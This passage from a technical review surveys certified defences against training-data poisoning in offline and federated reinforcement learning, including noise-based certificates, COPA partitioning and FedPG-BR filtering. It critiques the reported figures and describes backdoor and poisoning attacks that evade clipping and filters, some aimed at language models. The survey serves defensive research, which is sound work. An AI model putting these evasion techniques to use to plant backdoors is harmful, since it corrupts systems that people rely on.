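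A poisoned transition can do much more damage if the learner clips gradients after combining them rather than before. As printed, Liu and colleagues' algorithm clips only the gradient of the whole batch. Suppose the clipping threshold $C$ is 1 and a batch contains 31 honest transitions, whose gradients all have length 1 and point the same way, and one poisoned transition, whose gradient has length 1,000 and points the opposite way. The batch average is about −30, which clipping shortens to −1, so the poisoned transition reverses the update. If the learner clips each gradient first, the average is $(31-1)/32$, or about 0.94, and the poisoned transition shortens the update by 6%.

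Clipping the whole batch would still give some guarantee, but a single record could then move the clipped gradient by up to $2C$, so noise of $\sigma C$ would provide only half the stated noise multiplier. The learning signal would also be weaker, because the clipped batch gradient has length at most $C$, while the sum of separately clipped gradients could reach $32C$. The printed version is probably a slip, since Liu and colleagues refer to per-sample clipping elsewhere and Opacus, the software library they used, does the same.

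Clipping each transition's gradient does not limit the influence of a whole trajectory, which may contain hundreds of transitions. Liu and colleagues therefore adapt DP-FedAvg, which other researchers designed in 2017 to protect individual users in federated learning, by treating each trajectory as a user. The learner samples some trajectories and trains a separate copy of the current policy on each one. It clips the change in each copy's parameters to a maximum length of $C$, averages the changes and adds noise to the average. A trajectory can shift the sum of these changes by at most $C$, however many false transitions it contains.

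An operator has to choose between these procedures before training, and each covers attacks that the other does not. In one test on the game Freeway, where a trajectory averages about 2,050 transitions, the transition certificate covered 145 changed transitions in a typical state, about 7% of one trajectory. The trajectory certificate covered 58.7 trajectories, or about 120,000 transitions. But an attacker who changes a single step in each of 100 trajectories exceeds the trajectory certificate while staying within the transition certificate. Liu and colleagues leave a procedure that covers both kinds of attack to future work.

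### Certifying a single action

Liu and colleagues certify actions with the voting method from *Enhancing the Antidote*. Their 50 noisy policies vote in each state, and an action's share of the votes estimates the probability that noisy training produces a policy that chooses it. A search then finds the state's certified radius, the largest number of poisoned contributions that could not change the winning action.

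Fifty votes leave considerable uncertainty. Freeway has three possible actions. Even if all 50 policies choose the same one, the statistical method supports only the conclusion, at 99.9% confidence, that its true probability is at least 85% and that no other action's exceeds 15%. In the simple case where $\delta = 0$, such a lead survives as long as the combined $\varepsilon$ of all the poisoned contributions is below

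$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.852}{0.148} \approx 0.88 .$$

A vote of 35 to 15 is too close to certify, because the leading action's probability might be as low as 45% and the other's as high as 55%. If the operator trained 500 policies and they all agreed, the limit on $\varepsilon$ would rise to about 2.1, but this would take ten times as much training.

Liu and colleagues summarise a game with the stability ratio, a measure they take from COPA. If $r_t$ is the certified radius at step $t$ of a game with $H$ steps, the stability ratio at a threshold $\bar r$ is the share of steps whose radius reaches the threshold:

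$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbf{1}[r_t \ge \bar r].$$

A high stability ratio does not guarantee a high reward. For example, if a car's radii over four steps are 40, 40, 40 and 0, the stability ratio at a threshold of 10 is 75% and the mean radius is 30, but a pedestrian may enter the road at the step with radius 0. If poisoning changes the action at that step, the car arrives in states for which nobody has calculated a radius.

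### Certifying the reward

The reward certificate applies the inequality from the previous section to the average score of the noisy policies, which Liu and colleagues estimate from 500 plays. A lower bound requires subtracting the margin of $0.087b$ for sampling error, but their printed formula adds it. If their software also adds the margin, it overestimates the clean average by up to twice that amount, and the published lower bounds on reward are too high.

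Unlike the action vote, this certificate works with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and in random environments. But computing it requires a safe place to play the 500 games. Liu and colleagues had simulators, which a hospital may not have. Estimating the score from the stored records instead would use the contributions a second time, without clipping or noise, so the post-processing argument would no longer apply.

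### COPA: splitting the data

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first computable certificates for offline reinforcement learning against general poisoning. The method divides the trajectories into parts, usually 50, trains one policy on each part without noise, and has the policies vote. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns a trajectory into a number, assigns each trajectory to a part. For Atari games, the function adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory and takes the remainder after division by the number of parts. Because each assignment depends only on the trajectory itself, an attacker who inserts a false trajectory cannot move the others to different parts.

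Adding or removing one trajectory affects one part, and in the worst case it changes the vote of the policy trained on that part. Each changed vote can narrow the lead by two. If the leading action has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the certified radius is therefore

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

or sometimes one less, depending on how the system breaks ties. A vote of 40 to 8 gives a radius of 16. With 50 parts the radius cannot exceed 25, however large the dataset is. Wu and colleagues count the replacement of a trajectory as two changes, because the new trajectory may fall into a different part from the old one.

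This certificate has no failure probability and applies to the exact policy the operator deploys. However, each policy learns from only one part of the data. When Wu and colleagues split the data into 50 parts, this barely affected scores on Freeway or a highway driving task, but it lowered the average Breakout score from 98 to 60. The Breakout scores varied widely between runs.

Wu and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if the policies disagree there even though the best action is the same as in the preceding steps. To strengthen the certificate in such states, they also tried counting votes from several recent steps. In their illustration, six policies split three to three in the current state, so a single changed vote could alter the action. Over the last seven steps, they cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other, enough to keep the action unchanged if two policies were corrupted.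 This method helped slightly on Freeway, where the agent mostly keeps moving forward. On Breakout, which requires frequent changes of direction, counting votes over four steps lowered the average score from 60 to 15.

For the reward certificate, Wu and colleagues work out which actions an attack of a given size could cause in each state. Suppose 24 policies vote for a car to brake, 20 for it to coast and 6 for it to accelerate, and ties go against the attacker. Three corrupted policies are enough to make the car coast, but making it accelerate takes 12. A search then follows every such action into the next state, lists the possible actions there, and continues to the end of the game. The lowest total reward it finds is the certified floor.

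The search requires an exact prediction of the state that follows each action, so it works only for games without randomness. It also grows exponentially with the number of steps, so two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce about a million sequences. Wu and colleagues therefore limited the search to 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout, while Liu and colleagues give the default lengths as 2,000 and 600.

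### Results on two games and a robot

Liu and colleagues had 976 trajectories for Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, and 3,648 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They trained with DQN, which estimates the total future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, and with C51, which estimates a probability distribution over possible totals. Each radius in the table is a number of trajectories, averaged over the states in a set of games.

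| Game | Training | Reward, DQN | Reward, C51 | Mean radius, DQN | Mean radius, C51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | 21.3 | – | – |
| Freeway | Noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 16.9 | 16.1 | 32.6 | 22.1 |
| Freeway | Noise, $\sigma = 2$ | 16.6 | 15.3 | 58.7 | 37.8 |
| Freeway | Noise, $\sigma = 3$ | 16.0 | 15.1 | 102.4 | 49.7 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | 389.3 | – | – |
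| Breakout | Noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 366.6 | 369.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Breakout | Noise, $\sigma = 1.5$ | 320.8 | 270.4 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| Breakout | Noise, $\sigma = 2$ | 268.4 | 102.7 | 16.9 | 21.7 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 330.1 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

A fair comparison needs policies that play about equally well, and on that basis noise has a clear advantage over splitting on only one of the two games, Freeway. There, DQN with $\sigma = 2$ scores 16.6 and COPA scores 16.4, but the noisy policy's mean radius is almost six times as large. On Breakout, the closest match for DQN is $\sigma = 1.5$, and the radii are nearly equal, 7.6 against 6.6. With C51, no setting matches COPA's Breakout score of 330. At $\sigma = 1$ the noisy policy plays better than COPA but has a smaller radius, and at $\sigma = 1.5$ it plays worse but has a larger one.

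Liu and colleagues also report certified radii about five times as large as COPA's, but this compares only the single best state in each test. With DQN at the matched settings, the largest radius on Freeway was 66, against COPA's 13. On Breakout it was 99, against COPA's 25, which is the most COPA can certify with 50 parts. Few Breakout states can have come close to 99, since the mean radius was 7.6.

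The reward lost to noise varies greatly. On Freeway, DQN loses 16% of its reward at the lowest noise level and 20% at three times that level. On Breakout, $\sigma = 2$ lowers DQN's score by 30% and C51's by 74%, a difference Liu and colleagues attribute to DQN's greater ability to adapt to noisy training. The third test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run, and IQL, a learning method designed for offline data. The average reward fell from 96.47 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at $\sigma = 1$, 2 and 3, a loss of 14% at the highest level.

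C51 nevertheless has a larger mean radius than DQN at that noise level, 21.7 against 16.9. An action certificate guarantees only that poisoning will not change the action, which may be a bad one, so even a policy that always chose the same action would have a perfect stability ratio.

Some of the loss may come from the learning algorithm rather than the noise. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a private method that limits how far each update can move the policy and tunes this limit together with the noise. The paper reports a small effect on performance for "realistic privacy budgets". However, an $\varepsilon$ that protects people's records tolerably well may still be far too large to limit poisoning, as the census example showed.

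The results also depend heavily on the accounting method. The radii in the table come from Rényi accounting. On Freeway, switching to standard $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ accounting with the same noise reduces DQN's mean trajectory radius at $\sigma = 1$ from 32.6 to 0.3, which means at least 70% of the states had no certificate. At $\sigma = 3$, the mean drops from 102.4 to 20.0. On Breakout, every mean radius under standard accounting is 0.3 or less, so an operator who used it would conclude that the noise had achieved almost nothing.

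### Seven per cent against 0.008 per cent

Liu and colleagues claim a much larger advantage in the abstract of their paper, presented at ICLR in 2025. They write that performance falls by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work. In the body of the paper, they specify that the 7% is 7.17% of Freeway's trajectories and that the earlier work is COPA.

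The percentages 7.17% and 0.008% cannot refer to the same dataset. In a dataset of 976 trajectories, 7.17% is 70 trajectories, but 0.008% is less than a tenth of one. Wu and colleagues report that their own Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is about 10. The Breakout figures, 2.05% and 0.0075%, differ for the same reason.

| Game | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Ratio of percentages | Ratio of counts |
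|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 7.17% of 976, about 70 | 0.008% of 121,892, about 10 | 900 | 7 |
| Breakout | 2.05% of 3,648, about 75 | 0.0075% of 209,049, about 16 | 270 | 5 |

Most of the apparent advantage thus comes from dataset size. COPA's limit depends on the number of parts, so it falls as a percentage of the dataset when the dataset grows and the number of parts stays the same. A percentage would be the right measure if the attacker controlled a fixed share of all contributors, but counts matter more if the attacker can insert a fixed number of false trajectories.

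Even the counts are based on different guarantees. COPA guarantees a minimum score for a single game without randomness, cut off after 400 or 75 steps. The most it can certify in these shortened games is 5 points on Freeway and 2 on Breakout, so losing one point in Breakout is a 50% drop. Liu and colleagues certify the average score over full-length games and over the random noise in training. This average is more useful to most operators, although the one policy an operator deploys may do worse.

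Liu and colleagues count an altered trajectory as one change, while Wu and colleagues count it as two. Replacing a trajectory can shift the clipped sum twice as far as adding one. Unless Liu and colleagues allowed for this in their calculation, 70 changes would cover only 35 replaced trajectories.

Four of the paper's five authors have warned about how people read such figures. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create security risks by raising users' expectations too high.

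### Checking the trajectory figures

The figure of 70 trajectories is also hard to reconcile with the amount of noise. Liu and colleagues say they set the sampling rate to give batches of 32. If this means 32 of Freeway's 976 trajectories, a batch contains on average 2.3 of the 70 poisoned ones, which can shift the clipped sum by $2.3C$. Over 100 training steps, the shifts add up to $230C$ if they all point the same way. Independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about $30C$ at $\sigma = 3$, the highest level in the Freeway tests. The distributions of clean and poisoned runs would then barely overlap, so differential privacy could not guarantee half the reward.

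The transition certificates do not have this problem. With 145 poisoned transitions among 2 million, a batch of 32 rarely contains one. Over 100,000 steps, the shifts from poisoned transitions add up to about $230C$, while the noise at $\sigma = 2$ adds up to about $630C$.

Two things could explain the trajectory figures. The batch size may count transitions, in which case far fewer trajectories enter each step. The calculation may also use the group formula from *Enhancing the Antidote*, which is too optimistic when a batch contains several poisoned items. The paper gives neither the number of training steps nor the details of the group calculation, so readers cannot tell which explanation applies. Until someone recomputes the trajectory radii, they are less certain than the transition radii, as is the large Freeway advantage over COPA.

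### Attacks on the running robot

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues attack HalfCheetah policies they trained with trajectory-level noise at $\sigma = 2$. They choose 10% or 20% of the 2,000 trajectories and either replace every reward in them with a random number between −1 and 1 or reverse its sign. Without an attack, these policies average 87.0. Each row of the table summarises 150 runs.

| Attack | Trajectories poisoned | Average reward | Worst run | Certified floor |
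|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 200 | 79.7 | 76.5 | 48.8 |
| Random rewards | 400 | 75.9 | 72.0 | 23.2 |
| Reversed rewards | 200 | 68.5 | 61.3 | 48.8 |
| Reversed rewards | 400 | 61.0 | 56.4 | 23.2 |

Even the worst run stayed well above the certified floor. Liu and colleagues note that theory predicts this, since the floor covers the worst possible attack. But part of the gap may be due to weak attacks. Both attacks follow a fixed procedure, leave the states and actions unchanged, and use no knowledge of the defence. An attack designed for this defence could do more damage, as a new attack on FedPG-BR showed.

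Attacks on offline datasets are also improving. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that earlier ones were inefficient because they kept every local change within the same limit. Its more flexible attack succeeded against current learning algorithms.

The appendix has no results for the same attacks on policies trained without noise. IQL might withstand some false rewards by itself, so the table cannot show how much of the protection came from clipping and noise. The table also doesn't cover targeted attacks.

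### Newer approaches

COPA's count assumes that one false trajectory gives the attacker complete control of a policy's vote, which may be far from true. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) strengthens the splitting approach by instead using the internal details of trained networks to calculate the worst case for voting classifiers whose training labels an attacker has falsified. This method does not automatically extend to reinforcement learning, where the attacker can also falsify states and actions.

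An operator may care more about preventing a few dangerous actions than about keeping every action the same. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, calculate how many training examples an attacker must change to make a group of language models produce a particular harmful word or phrase. They describe this as the first certificate against targeted attacks, although Wu and colleagues' lists of possible actions already gave the same information for games. In the driving example above, the certificate against accelerating covers 11 corrupted policies, compared with two for the certificate against any change.

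Ghitu and Wicker certified an AI agent's choice of software tools against changes to 0.5% of the training data. The main drawback is speed, because every model in the group must run for each word. Wu and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale, where a Freeway game that took 2.5 seconds with one policy took 79 seconds with 50 policies and votes from several recent steps.

Training 50 noisy policies also takes a lot of computation, and the operator has to repeat it for every new learning method. *PrivORL* (2025) adds the noise earlier, while training a generator of artificial transitions with differential privacy. Any number of policies can then learn from the artificial data without further noise. By post-processing, a limit on each contribution's influence over the generator also applies to all of these policies. In one test, the noise lowered the artificial data's average score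 for matching simple statistics of the real data by only 0.03. But that test used $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows one contribution to multiply a probability by about 22,000. The method would need much more noise to offer a useful certificate against poisoning.

A small amount of data from a trusted source allows other defences. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish a vetted set of trajectories from the rest. The learner, which imitates the recorded behaviour, then gives more weight to trajectories that resemble the vetted ones. This method requires no knowledge of how the attacker altered the data, but it provides no certificate, and an attacker who can make false trajectories look like the vetted ones may evade it.

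Theorists have also studied attackers who control a fixed share of the dataset, without adding noise. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, let an attacker inspect the data and then change a share $\epsilon$ of the trajectories in any way. Their method estimates the value of actions with a form of regression that resists outliers. They assume that rewards and state changes are linear functions of a long list of features, of which only $s$ matter. With enough data, the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is then at most on the order of

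$$H^3\sqrt{s\,\kappa\,\epsilon},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the data covers the situations that the best policy would encounter. Making the attacker's share four times as large only doubles this bound.

Liu and colleagues' guarantee compares poisoned training with clean training, which may itself produce a poor policy. Tran and colleagues compare the result with the best possible policy, but their bound is too loose to be useful for a long game. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, the total reward cannot exceed 1,000, but the expression above equals 100 million when $s = \kappa = 1$ and 1% of the trajectories are corrupted.

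## Federated policy learning with malicious agents

Federated learning takes in new contributions every round, unlike training on a fixed dataset, so a malicious agent can study the latest policy before sending its next update. The server can add noise after combining a round's updates, so no agent can remove that noise, but the malicious agent can attack again in the next round. Most defences designed for this setting try to filter out bad updates instead of hiding them in noise.

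### One round of training

In each round, agent $i$ plays $B$ episodes with the server's current policy, whose parameters are $\theta$, and returns a gradient for the server to combine with the others:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{h}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h^k \mid s_h^k)\Big]\big[R(\tau_k) - c\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in parameters that would make the actions of episode $k$ more likely. The second is the episode's total reward $R(\tau_k)$ minus a fixed baseline $c$. With a baseline of 6, an episode with a reward of 10 gets a weight of 4 and one with a reward of 4 gets a weight of −2, so the update makes the first episode's actions more likely and the second's less likely.

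The server never sees the episodes, so it cannot check whether an agent computed its gradient honestly. Honest gradients also vary widely by chance, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. Running more episodes per round reduces this variation slowly, since halving the standard deviation takes four times as many episodes.

### FedPG-BR

The first federated method with a proven tolerance for malicious agents was FedPG-BR, which Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, designed for settings where fewer than half of the agents are malicious. They assume that a gradient computed from a single episode is never further than some known distance $\rho$ from the true gradient. Any two honest gradients are then at most $2\rho$ apart. The server uses this fact to filter what it receives:

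1. It finds every gradient that lies within $2\rho$ of more than half of all the gradients. Fan and colleagues call these vector medians.
2. It averages the vector medians and picks the one closest to that average.
3. It discards every gradient more than $2\rho$ from the one it picked, and averages the rest.

Because each agent averages $B$ episodes, honest gradients usually lie much closer together than $2\rho$. The server therefore first uses a threshold of $2\rho\sqrt{V/B}$, where $V = 2\ln(2n/\delta)$, $n$ is the number of agents and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that some honest gradients lie further apart than this. If fewer agents pass than the expected number of honest agents, the server uses $2\rho$ instead.

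Fan and colleagues show that a malicious gradient that passes the filter is at most $3\rho$ from the true gradient. The filter works somewhat like clipping, but it limits an update's distance from the other updates instead of its length. If three agents in ten are malicious and all pass, they can shift the average by up to $0.9\rho$. This shift matters most late in training, when the true gradient is short, possibly shorter than the shift.

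Fang and colleagues say the filter checks both direction and length, but the algorithm measures only distance. A gradient pointing the opposite way from the honest gradients is too far from them to pass when they are long compared with the threshold, but it may pass when they are short.

After filtering, the server takes several steps instead of one, and before each step it plays $b$ episodes of its own. It uses the direction

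$$v = \mu + \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\big[g(\tau_j\mid\theta) - w_j\, g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the filtered average, $\theta_0$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\theta$ is the current one. The sum estimates how much the gradient has changed since the round began. The weight $w_j$ corrects for the fact that the new policy generated the episodes. This lets the server get more use out of each round, but it does not repair a poisoned average. Any error in $\mu$ enters every step, and with $B = 16$ and $b = 4$ the server takes about four steps per round.

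### What the bound promises

Fan and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the expected squared length of the true gradient is at most

$$\frac{c_0}{T B^{1/3}} + \frac{8\rho^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 nB} + \frac{96\,\alpha^2\rho^2 V}{(1-\alpha)^2 B},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of malicious agents and $c_0$ depends on the task and the starting policy. More rounds shrink the first term and more agents shrink the second. Neither shrinks the third, which comes from the malicious agents, so only larger batches of episodes can reduce it. It grows about fifteenfold as the share of malicious agents rises from 10% to 30%.

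To bring the squared length below a target $\xi$, each agent must play a number of episodes on the order of

$$\frac{1}{n^{2/3}\,\xi^{5/3}} + \frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\xi^{5/3}} .$$

Ignoring constants, the second term exceeds the first once more than $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ agents are malicious, a threshold of ten in a group of a hundred. Beyond that point, adding agents hardly reduces the work each agent must do if the share of malicious agents stays the same.

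A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good policy. The gradient is zero at the best policy, but also at any mediocre policy that no small change would improve.

In tests with three malicious agents out of ten, FedPG-BR performed about as well as it did with ten honest agents. The malicious agents sent random vectors, acted at random, or reversed and enlarged their gradients. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, methods that used a plain average did worse with these ten agents than a single agent did alone. Fan and colleagues also designed colluding attackers who knew exactly how the filter worked, but they slowed learning only slightly.

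### Later guarantees

Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, bound the gap in reward between the final policy and the best possible one. They object to FedPG-BR's use of episodes played by the server, because in federated learning this could leak private data. In their method, the server only combines updates.

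Their analysis covers any rule $F$ whose output stays close to the average $\bar{x}$ of the honest updates:

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}\| \le \lambda \max_{i,j\ \text{honest}}\|x_i - x_j\| .$$

A smaller $\lambda$ means a better guarantee. The values in the table come from applying their formulas to 30 agents and a policy with at least 116 parameters. Minimum-diameter averaging takes the average of the updates that lie closest together, using as many updates as there are honest agents.

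| Rule | $\lambda$ with 1 malicious agent | $\lambda$ with 9 malicious agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.37 | 3.93 |
| Geometric median | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5.57 | 6.55 |

Minimum-diameter averaging has the best guarantee, but it requires comparing 14 million possible groups when nine of 30 agents are malicious. The trimmed mean takes little computation and does well when malicious agents are rare. The guarantees for the two medians barely improve as the number of malicious agents falls, so with either median, a larger group isn't guaranteed to learn faster.

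With the best rules, the number of episodes per agent needed to come within $\xi$ of the best reward is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n\xi^2}\Big(1 + \frac{f^2}{n}\Big),$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $f$ is the number of malicious agents. Out of 100 agents, ten malicious ones double the work and 30 multiply it by ten. Ganesh and colleagues argue from a known lower bound that no method can do fundamentally better. The trimmed mean reaches this rate only if the policy has few parameters compared with the number of agents, which is rarely true of neural networks. The shortfall also includes an extra term for how well the network can represent good policies.

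Both methods need a server that everyone trusts. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) removes the server. Every agent sends its gradient to all the others and combines the gradients it receives. A malicious agent can send different gradients to different agents, which makes the honest agents' policies drift apart. To prevent this, the agents exchange parameters in several more rounds, each of which at least halves the largest difference between the policies of a large group of honest agents.

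The method tolerates fewer than a quarter of the agents being malicious, compared with half when there is a server. It needs far more communication, since every exchange among $n$ agents takes about $n^2$ messages, each as large as the policy. If the share of malicious agents stays fixed as the group grows, the theory no longer guarantees that an agent learns faster by joining. But in tests with three malicious agents out of 13, honest agents learned faster together than alone. Without a server, there is no central party to add noise, so any noise would have to come from the agents themselves.

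### Clipping with a little noise

Researchers in supervised federated learning had already tried noise against backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger is present. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), the server clips each update at a limit $M$, combines the updates and adds a small amount of Gaussian noise. The paper assumes the attacker knows $M$. It sets the noise level by experiment, using just enough to limit the attacks, because a meaningful privacy guarantee would require much more.

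*FLAME* (2021) describes a more elaborate rule of the same name. The server groups the agents' models by the angles between them and discards the outliers. It then calculates how far each agent's model has moved from the previous global model and uses the median distance $S_t$ as the clipping limit. If five models have moved by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the limit is 3. The server clips and averages the remaining models, then adds noise with standard deviation $\lambda S_t$, where $\lambda$ comes from the standard formula for the Gaussian mechanism. As training settles and the models move less, the limit and the noise shrink.

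In practice the noise can be tiny. *DOPA* (2025), which presents a new backdoor attack, tests it against FLAME with $\lambda = 0.001$. By the Gaussian formula, this corresponds to $\varepsilon \approx 4{,}800$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, which gives no protection in the worst case. More noise alone would not make FLAME a certified defence, because the formula accounts for the length of an update but not for how one hostile update can affect which honest models the server discards.

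### Whether the clipping or the noise does the work

In the available experiments, most of the protection comes from clipping. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) compares clipping alone with clipping plus a little noise. On a dataset of Reddit comments, the backdoor worked about 62% of the time with clipping alone and 57% with both. The noise also lowered accuracy on the main task from 20% to 17%. On a dataset of tweets, adding noise reduced the backdoor's success from about 43% to 35%.

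*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) explains that clipping matters more than noise because the attack relies on making a large change to the model's parameters, which clipping directly prevents. However, settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

Attackers can adapt to clipping by keeping their updates short. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), attacks tuned to the length limit got past every defence tested, including clipping with weak noise. Noise is also weak against attacks that change only a few parameters. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) plants a backdoor in the parameters that represent rare words. The backdoor succeeded about 75% of the time even when the noise was strong enough to reduce the language model's normal performance.

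These results are weak evidence about larger amounts of noise. *DOPA* also tests a clipping limit of 1 with noise of standard deviation 0.0015. If a server averaged 100 updates with those settings, replacing one update could move the average by 0.02, or 13 standard deviations. The bell curves for the clean and poisoned results would share less than a billionth of their area, compared with 99.2% in the earlier example. Noise this weak cannot mask a hostile update's effect on the average, though it may disrupt a fragile attack.

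### The attack on existing filters

Fang and colleagues' attack, which cut FedPG-BR's Cart Pole reward to 101.4, also works against other defences. On Lunar Lander, a simulated Moon landing, it reduced the reward under the coordinate-wise median from 219.3 to −33.3. On Cart Pole, the geometric median and FLAME were also vulnerable, even though FLAME combines filtering, clipping and noise.

By default, the attackers knew every agent's update, which real attackers usually wouldn't. When they knew only their own updates and the server's rule, FedPG-BR still fell to 242.6. Starting the attack halfway through training also worked.

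The result is consistent with Fan and colleagues' theorem. For 30 agents playing 16 episodes each, the theorem requires a $\delta$ of at most 1/2,400, but Fang and colleagues ran FedPG-BR with 0.6. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only a small gradient, which a policy that scores 101 could have.

The new attack shows that the earlier tests were limited. Fan and colleagues found that attackers with perfect knowledge of the filter did little damage, but they tested only one strategy for such attackers. Ganesh and colleagues tested only random vectors, random actions and reversed gradients, so their experiments do not show how their method would perform against the new attack.

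### Voting groups

Fang and colleagues' voting defence still scored 500 with nine malicious agents, although a vote among five groups certifies an action against at most two. The certificate could cover all nine only if they fell into the same two groups, which has a probability of about 1 in 6,500 with six agents per group, so something else must explain the score. One possibility is that chance spreads the malicious agents unevenly. On average, two of the five groups would contain at most one malicious agent, and if the other three groups' policies go wrong in different situations, the better policies can still win most votes. The filter inside each group also matters, because voting failed when the groups used plain averages.

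When actions are continuous, such as the force on a cart, the system takes the geometric median of the policies' proposals. If $w$ is the furthest any clean policy's proposal lies from the combined action, then $m$ malicious agents in $K$ groups can move that action by at most

$$\frac{2w(K-m)}{K-2m}.$$

With five groups, this is $2.7w$ for one malicious agent and $6w$ for two. The guarantee is useful only where the clean policies nearly agree.

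The drawback of splitting the agents is that each policy learns from six agents instead of 30. By Fan and colleagues' bound for honest groups, each agent would need to play about three times as many episodes. Cart Pole is easy enough that this doesn't matter, but splitting might worsen results on a harder task.

### Stronger noise in policy learning

Federated agents may want to add noise to stop others from reconstructing their private experience from a gradient. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) demonstrated this attack and tested noise as a defence. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, adding noise with a variance of 0.00001 to each uploaded gradient gave a reward of 95.5, but the attacker still recovered 81% of the actions. A variance of 0.01 reduced recovery to 10% and the reward to 35. Noise without clipping also doesn't limit a malicious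 agent's influence, because the agent can send a larger update.

In *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, each user in a group of $K$ generates one trajectory with the current policy. Most of the experiments use $K = 8$. The algorithm computes an update from each trajectory, clips it to length $C$, averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C/K$ to every parameter. It uses each trajectory only once, so the privacy guarantee for a trajectory does not weaken as training continues.

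The choice of $C$ draws on an older idea in reinforcement learning, the trust region, which limits how far one update may change the policy. Large changes are risky because a bad policy also collects bad data. If $\kappa$ is the size of the trust region, $\eta$ the step size and $d$ the number of parameters, a noisy update based on one trajectory stays inside the region with probability at least $1-\beta$ when

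$$C \le \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa\beta}{1+\sigma^2 d}} .$$

For large $d$, doubling $\sigma$ roughly halves the permitted $C$. The total noise $\sigma C$ then stays about the same while the learning signal shrinks, so stronger privacy slows learning instead of making the policy change erratically. The formula treats all parameters alike, although some affect the policy's behaviour much more than others, so the paper tunes $C$ by trial in the larger experiments.

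The table compares the method with PPO, a standard algorithm that also limits the size of policy changes. The noise multiplier stands in brackets.

| Task | PPO, no noise | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 493.2 | 496.4 (1) | 375.5 (3) |
| Acrobot | −82.1 | −83.0 (1) | −89.8 (3) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,105.5 | 1,548.9 (0.05) | 1,328.4 (0.1) |
| Hopper | 2,208.2 | 645.0 (0.05) | 808.9 (0.1) |
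| Insulin dosing, same meals daily | 78.9 | 109.9 (0.1) | 17.2 (0.5) |
| Insulin dosing, varied meals | 99.5 | 20.7 (0.1) | −24.9 (0.5) |

On the two simplest tasks, a noise multiplier of 1 barely reduces the reward. On the running-robot tasks, 20 times less noise still reduces it by between 26% and 71%. The insulin results vary so much between runs that they support few conclusions.

The privacy guarantees for the harder tasks are very weak. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the paper's formula for large $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 5$ for a multiplier of 1 and $\varepsilon \approx 290$ for a multiplier of 0.05. For the insulin task with a multiplier of 0.1, the paper reports $\varepsilon \approx 38$, but the same formula gives at least 50 for any $\delta$.

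### The influence bound it implies

The method was designed for privacy and the paper doesn't test it against poisoning, but its noise also limits the effect of poisoning. Replacing one honest trajectory with a hostile one can move the average update by up to $2C/K$, or $2/\sigma$ standard deviations of the noise. If the same user does this in $k$ rounds, the total shift can reach $2\sqrt{k}/\sigma$ standard deviations. The exact worst-case formula for Gaussian noise then gives a lower bound on the average reward. The table shows this bound for Cart Pole, treating the measured scores as the true averages.

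| Rounds attacked | Floor at $\sigma = 1$ | Floor at $\sigma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 496 | 376 |
| 1 | 336 | 252 |
| 4 | 30 | 128 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 47 |

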